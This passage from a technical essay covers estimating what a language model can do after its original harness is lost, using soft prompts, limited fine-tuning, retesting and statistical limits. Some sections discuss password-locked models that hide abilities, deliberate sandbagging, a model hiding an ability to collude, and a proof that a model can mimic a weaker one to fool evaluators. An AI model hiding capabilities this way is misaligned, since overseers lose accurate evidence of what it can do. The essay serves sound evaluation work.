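Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, measures how much extra input the model needs. A *soft prompt* is a series of input embeddings that match no actual words. Training adjusts their numbers directly until the model does the task as well as possible, while its weights stay fixed. If $L(M, D, n)$ is the loss of model $M$ on task data $D$ with $n$ trained vectors, and $T$ is the highest loss that counts as success, the *conditional distance* is

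$$C(M, D, T) = \min \{\, n : L(M, D, n) \le T \,\}.$$

A low loss means the model gives the correct next token a high probability. Nordby tested models with 70 to 410 million parameters and one with 1.1 billion, all tiny by current standards. The table compares repeating a single token with predicting moves in chess games.

| Trained vectors | Repetition, 70 million parameters | Chess, 70 million | Chess, 160 million |
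|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1 | 2.99 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 1.95 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 1.55 | 1.41 |
| 16 | 0.0002 | 1.31 | 1.20 |
| 64 | 0 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| 256 | not tested | 1.01 | 0.944 |
| 512 | not tested | 0.994 | 0.922 |
| 1,024 | not tested | 0.995 | 0.910 |

If the threshold is a loss of 1.0, four vectors are enough for repetition, while chess needs 512 in the smaller model and 256 in the larger one, among the sizes Nordby tried. But the same loss doesn't mean the same level of skill on both tasks. Even the best chess result came from a model that struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suggests that the vectors improved surface features, such as how moves are written, and that the models had little chess ability to reveal.

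Soft prompts suit the problem of a lost harness quite well, because a soft prompt, like a system prompt, changes the model's input and leaves its weights alone. An investigator could train a few vectors where the system prompt used to be. If four vectors restored a skill, a short piece of lost text might have done the same. Nordby didn't test this. Most of his training runs also stopped before the results had settled, so a large measured distance may only mean that the search was too short.

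A different approach changes the weights but limits how many can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, by Donoway and colleagues, compares a pretrained model with a fully fine-tuned version and asks how much of the difference returns after training only $k$ parameters:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{s_k - s_0}{s_{\text{full}} - s_0}.$$

Here $s_0$ is the pretrained model's score, $s_k$ its score after training $k$ parameters and $s_{\text{full}}$ its score after full fine-tuning. If those scores were 20%, 40% and 60%, the share would be one half. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to 50% of the difference between $s_0$ and $s_{\text{full}}$, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*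 (2026) describes a method that can train as few as one parameter, shared by all the adapted parts of the model.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score on a task when the program can use the model. With models that had only been pretrained, strong performance was possible but often required programs of megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training, less than a kilobyte was enough. A kilobyte is about the length of a short system prompt, so if a recovered chat model did a task well in its original service, a small addition may be enough to restore that performance. The experiments covered only mathematics, translation and following instructions.

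### Counting the information that training adds

Two models can start with the same score and end with the same score after training, although one already had the ability and the other learned it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, therefore measure how much useful information the model takes from the examples on the way. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on example $i$ just before the model trains on it, and let $L_{\text{test}}$ be the finished model's average loss on new examples. The *excess description length* is

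$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \ell_i - L_{\text{test}} \right).$$

Suppose two models both start with a loss of 2.0 and finish at 0.4. The first has losses of 2.0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 on its four training examples. Its total loss above the final value is $1.6 + 0.1 + 0 + 0 = 1.7$ nats, or about 2.5 bits. The second needs 1,000 examples, with an average loss of 1.2, so its total is $1{,}000 \times 0.8 = 800$ nats, or more than 1,100 bits. The first model almost certainly needed a hint about what to do, while the second looks like it had to learn the task.

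*Bits That Count* applies this measure to several model families on tasks ranging from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. Revealing an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a comparable level. Control experiments varied whether the model had relevant knowledge beforehand.

Donoway and colleagues point out that learning the answer format by itself causes an early drop in loss. If a model recovered without its harness has to get used to an unfamiliar format, it would show this drop whether or not it could do the task. The investigator should also check that the model gets more answers right.

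### Whether training revealed the ability or taught it

Suppose a recovered model fails a programming test but passes after an investigator fine-tunes it on correct solutions. Its developer could reasonably object that the investigator had taught it to program. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) supports this objection, arguing that supervised training on good enough demonstrations may pass on behaviour that the model would not have produced by itself. Reinforcement learning, however, may only make existing behaviour more frequent.

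Experiments with password-locked models show that a model with a hidden ability often recovers it quickly. To infer a hidden ability from quick improvement, an investigator also needs to know that models without the ability don't improve as fast.

Using very few examples helps show that a model already had an ability, because one solved programming problem can't contain most of what a model needs to solve hundreds of different ones. But the test problems have to differ enough from the example that the model can't succeed by copying it. In the auditing game, a single demonstration brought most models close to 100% at tic-tac-toe, but their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves it had seen.

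Limiting the number of trained parameters caps how much training can store. One hundred parameters at 16 bits each hold 200 bytes, which is enough for a short rule such as "answer with one letter" but hardly enough for a programming language. The cap is looser at the tens of thousands of parameters that may be needed to recover 95% of the difference. Counting soft-prompt vectors can also understate how much was trained. For chess, Nordby used a small network to produce each vector from the players' ratings, so he trained far more parameters than the vector count suggests.

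Restoring an ability by training on unrelated data is the most direct evidence that the model already had it. Ordinary chat examples restored the ability to find flaws in code in the early models that Finke and colleagues built, and those examples can't have taught it. Greenblatt and colleagues saw a weaker effect when they trained a locked model on the weak model's own poor answers, which slightly raised its score on two of four tasks. A failure to restore an ability is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because Oak's hidden skill didn't respond to training on other tasks.

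The investigator can also give the same training to a comparison model that is known to be weak. In the auditing game, one demonstration raised the honest reference model's score by 10 points on part of a reasoning test. A gain of 10 points in a recovered model would therefore be unremarkable on that test, while a gain of 40 would need another explanation. The recovered model could have hidden ability, or it might be larger and learn faster from the same example.

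Revealing an ability and teaching it are not clearly separate. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) examined how a model learned to match medical terms with their code numbers. The model learned pairs sooner if it already had partial knowledge of them. In such cases, the improvement may come partly from recovering existing knowledge and partly from learning something new, and no control can measure exactly how much comes from each.

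It would be very hard to argue that training taught a model a new skill if the gain took only a few examples and few changed parameters, came from training unrelated to the skill, and didn't appear in a similar but weaker model. Most real cases will be less clear. How much this matters depends on the investigator's question. An investigator estimating what performance the model can reach can include a skill that anyone could add with little training, but one making a claim about the model's past performance can't rely on a skill that the investigation itself may have added.

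Oak's password, a particular indentation, raised its score by 13 points, while fine-tuning on one demonstration raised it by about 35. If someone had deployed Oak with that indentation and later lost the harness, fine-tuning would have led them to overestimate its past performance by more than 20 points. Fine-tuning may have taught Oak the extra ability, or Oak may already have had it without the password bringing it out.

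### What carries over to a lost harness

An accidental template mismatch should, in one respect, be easier to undo than a deliberate password lock. Password-locked models were trained on thousands of examples to give poor answers without the password, but nobody trained the recovered model to fail without its template. The correct template should therefore restore its performance at once, and a nearly correct one may restore most of it.

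Greenblatt and colleagues consider their results less informative about accidental failures. Their locking procedure trained each model to give strong answers to exactly the kind of problem they later tested, so those answers were probably easy to recover. In accidental failures, good answers may be less prominent and recovery may take many more examples. This concern seems small for a skill that the developer trained in the original template over millions of tasks, but it's more serious for an agent whose performance depended on a customer's long and unusual instructions.

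Fine-tuning also can't replace missing software, and Greenblatt and colleagues explicitly say that their method can't estimate the gains from tools and scaffolds. It makes sense to repair the parser and provide working tools before training. Any training should use a copy of the weights, because the originals are the only direct evidence of the model that was in use.

The biggest difference is that nobody has the password, so the investigator has no unlocked score to compare with the recovered one. A related model with a known harness can partly make up for this. The investigator can remove the same parts from that harness, apply the same recovery method and see how close the score comes to the published one. If the method raises the related model's score from 20% to 55% and the published score is 58%, the method at least works on that kind of loss. If the score only reaches 35%, a similar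 result on the recovered model provides very little evidence about what the weights can do.

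## What a failed test proves, and how to set lower and upper limits

An investigator who has rebuilt what they can of the harness, and perhaps trained a copy of the weights, still has only a list of passes and failures. If the model solves a task, then the weights and that harness together can solve it, and later failures don't change that unless the answer leaked or the grader was wrong. If the model fails, the investigator has learned only that it did not solve the task with this harness.

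*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting security flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the test's buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. With the same weights and a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Anyone who had reported 5% as the model's limit would have understated it by a factor of 20.

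### Capability for a stated amount of effort

*Capability* is hard to define here. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". This account separates ability from any one performance, but it doesn't settle whether a model that has lost its harness can still do a task. If the model writes a correct tool call and no program runs it, the model has arguably tried as hard as it can, yet the task remains undone.

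A more useful definition names the harnesses and the effort. For weights $W$ and a test $T$, let $s(W, h, T)$ be the expected score with harness $h$. Capability is then the best score over a class of harnesses $\mathcal{H}$ that cost no more than a budget $b$ to build and run:

$$C(W, T;\, \mathcal{H}, b) = \max_{h \in \mathcal{H},\ \text{cost}(h) \le b} s(W, h, T).$$

The score from any harness in the class is a lower limit on $C$. A low score from one harness doesn't show that $C$ is low, because another might do better. Widening the class or raising the budget can raise $C$ but never lower it, so "the model's capability" has no definite value unless both are specified. The investigator also has to state whether the class allows fine-tuning, which changes the weights.

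For past performance, the only relevant harness is the original one. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, makes a related distinction between the bare model and the deployed system. In a test of the bare model, a prompt or a tool result is just more input, but in a test of the deployed system, which is what past performance describes, a new template or scaffold creates a different system.

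*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) defines elicitation as finding the score that someone could probably reach by enhancing the model about as much as a motivated bad actor would, including through fine-tuning, prompting and extra computing per task. This definition suits leaked weights well, but it doesn't tell evaluators when to stop. DeepMind concedes that the score can always be improved somehow, and that the right amount of effort is an open question. It thinks it would probably be too conservative, and a poor use of effort, for evaluators to do more than any likely attacker.

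Developers can also be vague about the attacker they assume. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one company's policy that matches elicitation to the resources of likely attackers. It gives the policy 75% on this point, marking it down partly because the company never states what resources it assumes. A report on a recovered model also needs to state them, for example as "one engineer, six weeks, public software and no fine-tuning", so that readers can compare them with the resources of an actual thief or government.

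### Retesting the best result

Investigators tend to report the highest score they found, which chance has usually inflated a little. Suppose 50 harnesses each have a true success rate of 40%, and each attempts 100 tasks. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 4.9 percentage points. If the scores were independent, the highest of the 50 would average about 51%.

Real configurations tend to pass and fail the same tasks, which makes the inflation smaller. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that choosing a winner and reporting its score from the same data overstated performance by 1.5 points with three candidates and 4.0 points with 50. An estimate that kept the final scoring separate from the choice was within 0.4 points of true performance. The two systems in the experiment had identical true performance, but the one with more candidates looked better. An investigator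 who tries 50 prompts on a recovered model and one on a familiar model would bias the comparison in the same way.

The remedy is to set some tasks aside before the search begins. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) is a good example. The team chose a prompt with the help of 24 validation tasks, then tested it on 500 others covering 254 topics, none of which appeared in the tasks used for the search. The chosen prompt still beat the original by 0.079 on the team's scoring scale. For software repairs, the equivalent would be to keep all the tasks from one code repository on the same side of the split, so that a harness tuned to that repository gains no advantage in the retest.

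Choosing the best of many harnesses inflates the success rate, but it doesn't cast doubt on an individual success that someone can verify. If one harness in 50 yields a correct and original proof, the weights can produce that proof. A correct answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't justify the same confidence, because the model could have guessed it.

Even a careful retest shows only how the model performs on tasks similar to those in the test. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a score of 60% on a set of security questions predicts about the same score on other questions from that set, but that real tasks don't come from a standard set and may be easier or harder for the model.

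### Successes in the old logs

Logs from the original deployment can also supply a lower limit. One verified success shows that the original system could do that task. The success also counts towards reachable performance, as long as somebody could still provide whatever the old harness provided. If the agent had access to a private database that no longer exists, the same weights may not be able to repeat it.

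A log that ends with "task complete" shows only that the model wrote those words, so the investigator should run a fresh check on the finished work. It is harder to tell whether the model or the scaffold was responsible for a success. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, seven models submitted byte-identical results because the scaffold had made all the decisions that mattered. The grader also checked only the form of the answer, so an invented set of records scored as well as the correct one. Logs from such a system could show many successes whichever model it was running.

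Users help as well. A programmer who tells the agent that the bug is in the date parser may have done the hardest part of the job. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, has a way to measure such help. It breaks a task into steps and sets the earlier steps to a chosen state before testing the next one:

$$\text{Cap}(X_i;\, a) = P\big(X_i = 1 \mid do(A_{\text{earlier}} = a)\big).$$

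Here $X_i = 1$ means that the model completes step $i$, and $do(\cdot)$ means that the evaluator sets the earlier steps instead of observing how they turn out. The evaluator tests the model under three conditions: with no help, with correct results from the earlier steps, and with deliberately wrong results.

With a rebuilt harness, an investigator could replay a logged session with the user's hint, without it and with a false hint. If the model finished the repair in 70% of replays with the hint and 20% without, the hint accounts for much of the success. The investigator could also run a weak, familiar model in the same session. If that model also finishes the repair, the logged success is poor evidence that the recovered model was strong.

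To estimate a success rate, the investigator needs every session from some period, or at least a sample that nobody chose by its outcome. A folder of saved sessions would overstate the rate, because people keep the impressive ones.

### No successes in 100 attempts

Now suppose the model attempts something 100 times and never succeeds. Statisticians in medicine face this problem when a small trial produces no cases of a side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the upper limit. If the true rate is $\pi$, the probability of $n$ independent trials with no events is $(1-\pi)^n$. The 95% limit $\pi_u$ is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

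$$(1-\pi_u)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi_u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For $n = 100$, this gives 2.95%. A common shortcut, $3/n$, gives almost the same answer when $n$ is larger than about 30. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) applies the shortcut to language models. After 128 failed samples, the limit is about 2.3%, and the study treats such a task as effectively impossible for the model in its current state.

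If the trials were 100 attempts at one task, 3% is the upper limit on the model's chance of success per attempt at that task. If they were single attempts at 100 randomly chosen tasks, 3% is the upper limit on its average success rate over the whole collection, and the model may still be good at a rare kind of task that the sample missed.

In both cases, the limit applies only to the harness tested. If the parser rejects every answer, 10,000 failed attempts give an upper limit of 0.03%, but the weights might still solve half the tasks with a working parser. More attempts tighten the limit on $s(W, h, T)$ but don't make it more informative about a different $h$.

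*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells medical reviewers who see no adverse events to ask how thorough the detection methods were. For a recovered model, the best way to check the methods is a *positive control*, a test that should succeed if the equipment works. The investigator runs a well-documented model through the same harness on the same tasks. If that model has a published score of 30% but also scores zero here, the harness or the grader is at fault. If it succeeds, the investigator can rule out a fault that would stop every model, but the harness may still have the wrong template or tools for the recovered one.

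### Several attempts at each task

Even with a 3% upper limit on its success rate, a model can still be likely to succeed at least once over many attempts. If the true rate is exactly 3%, another 100 attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one success. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) therefore separates accuracy, the chance of success on one attempt, from capability, which is whether a correct answer is among those the model could plausibly produce. For a task with success probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. The paper usually counts a task as within the model's capability if $p$ is above a threshold between 0.1% and 1%.

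| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 65.1% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

These figures are useful only if something can recognise the successful attempt. A hidden test or a proof checker can do that, and a thief trying passwords can see when one works. Making 100 attempts at a business report mostly adds reading, because nobody can easily verify which attempts are right. Random guesses must also be unlikely to succeed. On a question with four options, ten random guesses include the right answer about 94% of the time.

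The average success rate isn't enough to predict how much more attempts would help. In the earlier example, eight attempts per task raised a 20% success rate to 83% because the model had the same chance on every task. A model that always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest also averages 20%, but its success rate would still be 20% after eight attempts.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) separates these cases by reporting a floor, the share of tasks solved on every attempt, and a ceiling, the share solved on at least one. In its example, a model gets four attempts at each of ten tasks. If it always solves nine of them and never the tenth, both figures are 90%. If it solves each of those nine on some attempts but not all, the ceiling is still 90% but the floor is zero. For a recovered model, a wide gap suggests that retries, or a better way of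 choosing among attempts, would raise the score a lot.

### When elicitation can set an upper limit

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations can't set upper limits at all, because no principled method shows whether elicitation has brought out everything a model can do. However, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argues in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* that elicitation can bound a model's performance under assumptions that evaluators can state and partly check.

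Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides want to set limits on different things. Redwood uses the term *human-bounding elicitation* for work that sets an upper limit on what particular people could get from a model. A red team stands in for those people, and the argument depends on the team having at least as much skill and labour as they do. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which would outnumber the likely pool of lone terrorists and probably have better skills. Barnett and Thiergart accept this kind of argument in principle but doubt that current evaluations meet the standard. They add that once weights leak, attackers are on roughly the same footing as the evaluators.

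Any upper limit on what a thief could do with leaked weights also needs a date, because no red team can anticipate everything that researchers will discover later. Redwood suggests repeating the tests as scaffolds and training methods improve. This works while the developer keeps the model on its own secure servers and can react to the results, but nobody can recall a stolen file.

Redwood's other category, *generalization-bounding elicitation*, covers models that perform better in real use than in testing because something in the real inputs triggers an ability. Redwood is mainly concerned with deliberate sandbagging, but losing the harness creates a similar gap. Redwood gives two arguments that elicitation has closed the gap. One is for prompting a "helpful-only" model, which developers train to comply even with dangerous requests. The other is for fine-tuning on the ability in question.

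| Method | What has to be true | Difficulty with a lost harness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a helpful-only model | evaluators have listed the ways it might underperform, general training has removed most of them, and the rest are unlikely | general training doesn't correct a missing tool or a wrong template, and the investigator may have no helpful-only version |
| Fine-tuning on the ability | underperformance on the test would also occur on the training tasks, training penalises it, and training then removes it | training can't replace missing software, and good demonstrations may be scarce |

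The fine-tuning argument can fail if the training tasks don't involve the hidden ability. Redwood imagines ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing. If the model hides only its ability to collude with other models, and that task is in the test half, training may never correct this. Accidental faults are easier to deal with in this respect, since a wrong template usually affects both the training and test tasks.

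Poor demonstrations are a greater danger for a recovered agent. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents call the scoring function about eight times as often as human experts. Training such an agent to copy human solutions could remove a habit that helps it. Training it on successful sessions from its own logs, if any survive, would avoid this.

Model organisms can test whether elicitation works, but only up to the performance researchers have already seen. Redwood calls this the problem of an inaccessible ceiling. A method that restores a locked model from 15% to its known unlocked score of 60% passes the test, even if an unknown method would have reached 75%.

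A failed test proves less if the model might be hiding its abilities on purpose. Mahran proves that a model can appear no more discerning than its evaluator if it draws every distinction the evaluator draws and knows how the evaluator perceives its answers. No test of behaviour can expose an exact imitation of a weaker model, so an upper limit based on behaviour alone has to assume that the model is cooperating. The proof concerns idealised agents, and no current model is known to imitate a weaker one perfectly. But *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly concludes that tests aren't yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

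### Comparing the model with documented ones

Another approach is to check how well similar models do in a proper harness. Size is the easiest to match, because the investigator can count the weights. Training compute is harder to match, because a standard estimate is $6ND$ for a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens, and $D$ isn't stored in the weights.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, show why compute is a poor basis for a match anyway. They collected benchmark scores for 77 base models from 21 families. Three underlying ability scores explained about 97% of the variation in those results, and the first, a kind of general ability, explained nearly 80%. They write the relationships as

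$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f, \qquad \sigma^{-1}(E_m) \approx \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha,$$

where $S_m$ holds the ability scores of model $m$, $C_m$ is its training compute, and $E_m$ is its error rate on some more complex task. The function $\sigma^{-1}$ stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. The constants in the left-hand equation depend on the family $f$, because some developers get much more ability from the same compute. Those in the right-hand equation don't, so two models from different families with the same ability scores should do about equally well on the complex task.

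Ruan and colleagues fitted the relationship to weaker models and accurately predicted the results of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, a set of agent tasks. Scores on a simple programming test were especially useful for these predictions. The researchers also found that fitting to 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same predictions as fitting to all 47, so an investigator wouldn't need to test dozens of models for such a comparison.

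Suppose a recovered model solves only 15% of a set of agent tasks, while models with similar scores on simple tests solve 45% to 55%. A harness fault would be a good guess. However, 55% isn't an upper limit, because the recovered model may have had better training for agent work than any of those models.

Post-training is the main reason a match can fail. Ruan and colleagues used only base models in their main analysis to avoid the complications of instruction tuning. They found similar results for chat models, but those models came out before developers trained so heavily on reasoning and tool use. Two models with the same origin can now differ greatly, as Llama-Nemotron Nano and Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B did in mathematics.

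Matching on prediction loss, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, needs no chat template but has the same weakness. Loss mostly reflects the original training on general text, and later training can make a model a much better agent without making it better at predicting web pages. The comparison should use loss per character, since models divide text into tokens differently.

A wrong reasoning setting hardly affects scores on knowledge tests, as the gpt-oss results showed, so these tests are a good choice when the investigator is unsure of the harness. For the same reason, they reveal little about the reasoning ability that later training added. Hard mathematics or programming problems would reveal more, but a faulty harness can lower those scores. A match on knowledge tests can show roughly what class of model the investigator has, but not how well the developer carried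 out the later training.

### An inner and an outer limit

*LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) proposes reporting two limits together. The inner limit comes from behaviour the evaluator has elicited, including any mixture of the strategies found so far. The outer limit comes from probes, which are test problems designed to push the system in many directions. The system's true best performance within a fixed budget lies between the two limits, and the distance between them shows how much remains unknown.

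The inner limit is the usual lower limit. The outer limit depends on the strong assumption that the evaluator's best result on each probe is within a known distance $\epsilon$ of the best possible result. For example, if the best harness scores 60% on a probe and the evaluator knows that no harness within the budget could beat it by more than 5 points, the outer limit is 65%, plus an allowance for sampling error. But nobody knows $\epsilon$ for a recovered model. The evaluator could estimate it from a related model with a known harness, but the outer limit would then be reliable only if the two models are similar enough.

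Liu's formula also requires about $3.5 \times 10^{22}$ probes to guarantee an error of at most 0.1, even for a toy problem with ten possible situations and two possible actions in each. Far fewer might be enough in practice, since the formula gives a number that is always sufficient, but nobody could apply the method directly to a coding agent. Publishing both limits, with the assumption behind the outer one, is still worth copying.

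Some upper limits need no such assumption. Liu also proves that if two situations look identical to a system, it has to respond to both in the same way. Without a weather tool, a model asked for the current temperature in Paris may receive the same input whether it is 12°C or 22°C outside, so if both are equally likely, it can't be right more than half the time. This limit holds for every harness that supplies no current information, but no longer applies once the model can read a thermometer.

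### Why a published gap isn't a correction factor

Adjusting a raw score by an elicitation gap from the literature can give a score above 100%. In the Naptime result, the scaffold and repeated attempts multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's score by 20, a gain of 95 percentage points. For a model with a raw score of 15%, multiplying by 20 gives 300%, and adding 95 points gives 110%.

The gaps also vary far too much, from 4 points or less for most models in *PLE* to 37 points for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. UK AISI warns that current elicitation methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. A gap also depends on how poor the raw harness was, so the same model can have a gap of 5 points in one laboratory and 40 in another.

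Published examples probably show larger losses than is typical, because an engineer who finds that a template fault lowered a score by 36 points is more likely to write about it than one who spends a week on prompts and gains one point. A few systematic studies do report small differences, which partly offsets this bias. Published cases can show that a large error is possible, but testing a related model with the same parts removed gives a better estimate of the error in a particular recovery.

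### From a raw score to a reported range

In this invented example, a team recovers a 70-billion-parameter chat model with its tokenizer, but without its template, scaffold or tools. The team also has one month of complete logs from a service that repaired software. It collects 400 repair tasks and reserves 200 for a final test. One engineer then spends six weeks on the harness, without fine-tuning the model.

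| Step | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Generic harness on the 200 search tasks | 30 solved, or 15% | measured |
| Template under which the logged replies are most probable | 28% on the same tasks | score measured; match with the original template inferred |
| Best of 12 combinations of reasoning setting, output limit and scaffold | 46% on the same tasks | measured, but inflated by the choice |
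| That combination on the 200 reserved tasks | 84 solved, or 42% | measured |
| Related model with the same parts removed and rebuilt | 50%, against 58% in its own harness | measured on the related model |
| Recovered model with a harness as good as the original | 42 + 8 = 50% | inferred, assuming the same shortfall |
| Extra gain for a better-resourced actor | 10 points | assumed |
| Repairs in the month of logs | 66 of 120 passed a new check, 48 of them without decisive help from the user | passes measured; the user's share inferred |

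In the retest, the model succeeded on 84 of 200 tasks, which puts the lower limit of a one-sided 95% interval for its success rate at about 36%. This limit accounts for chance in which tasks were chosen, assuming the reserved tasks are a fair sample of their kind.

For the upper end, the team starts from about 48%, the highest rate that fits the retest at the same confidence level. It adds 8 percentage points for the shortfall seen in the related model and 10 for an actor with more time and data, which gives 66%. This is a planning figure, not a statistical limit, because no test supports the 10 points. Using 0 instead of 10 would give 56%, and using 20 would give 76%. If the report lists the 10 points separately, readers who disagree with that guess can substitute their own.

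The team can measure past performance from the logs. Over that month, the service completed 55% of its repairs, and 40% without decisive help from the user. These figures come from real requests, which may have been easier or harder than the 400 test tasks, so the team shouldn't average them with the test results.

The team could then report: "With six weeks' work by one engineer and no fine-tuning, the model solves at least 36% of tasks like these, at 95% confidence. We estimate that it would solve about 50% with a harness as good as the original. We would plan for a well-resourced actor to reach 66%, but we have not shown that this is the maximum. In the logged month, the original service completed 55% of its repairs, though users supplied the decisive step in some of them." The raw score of 15% should go in the appendix, with a description of the harness that produced it.
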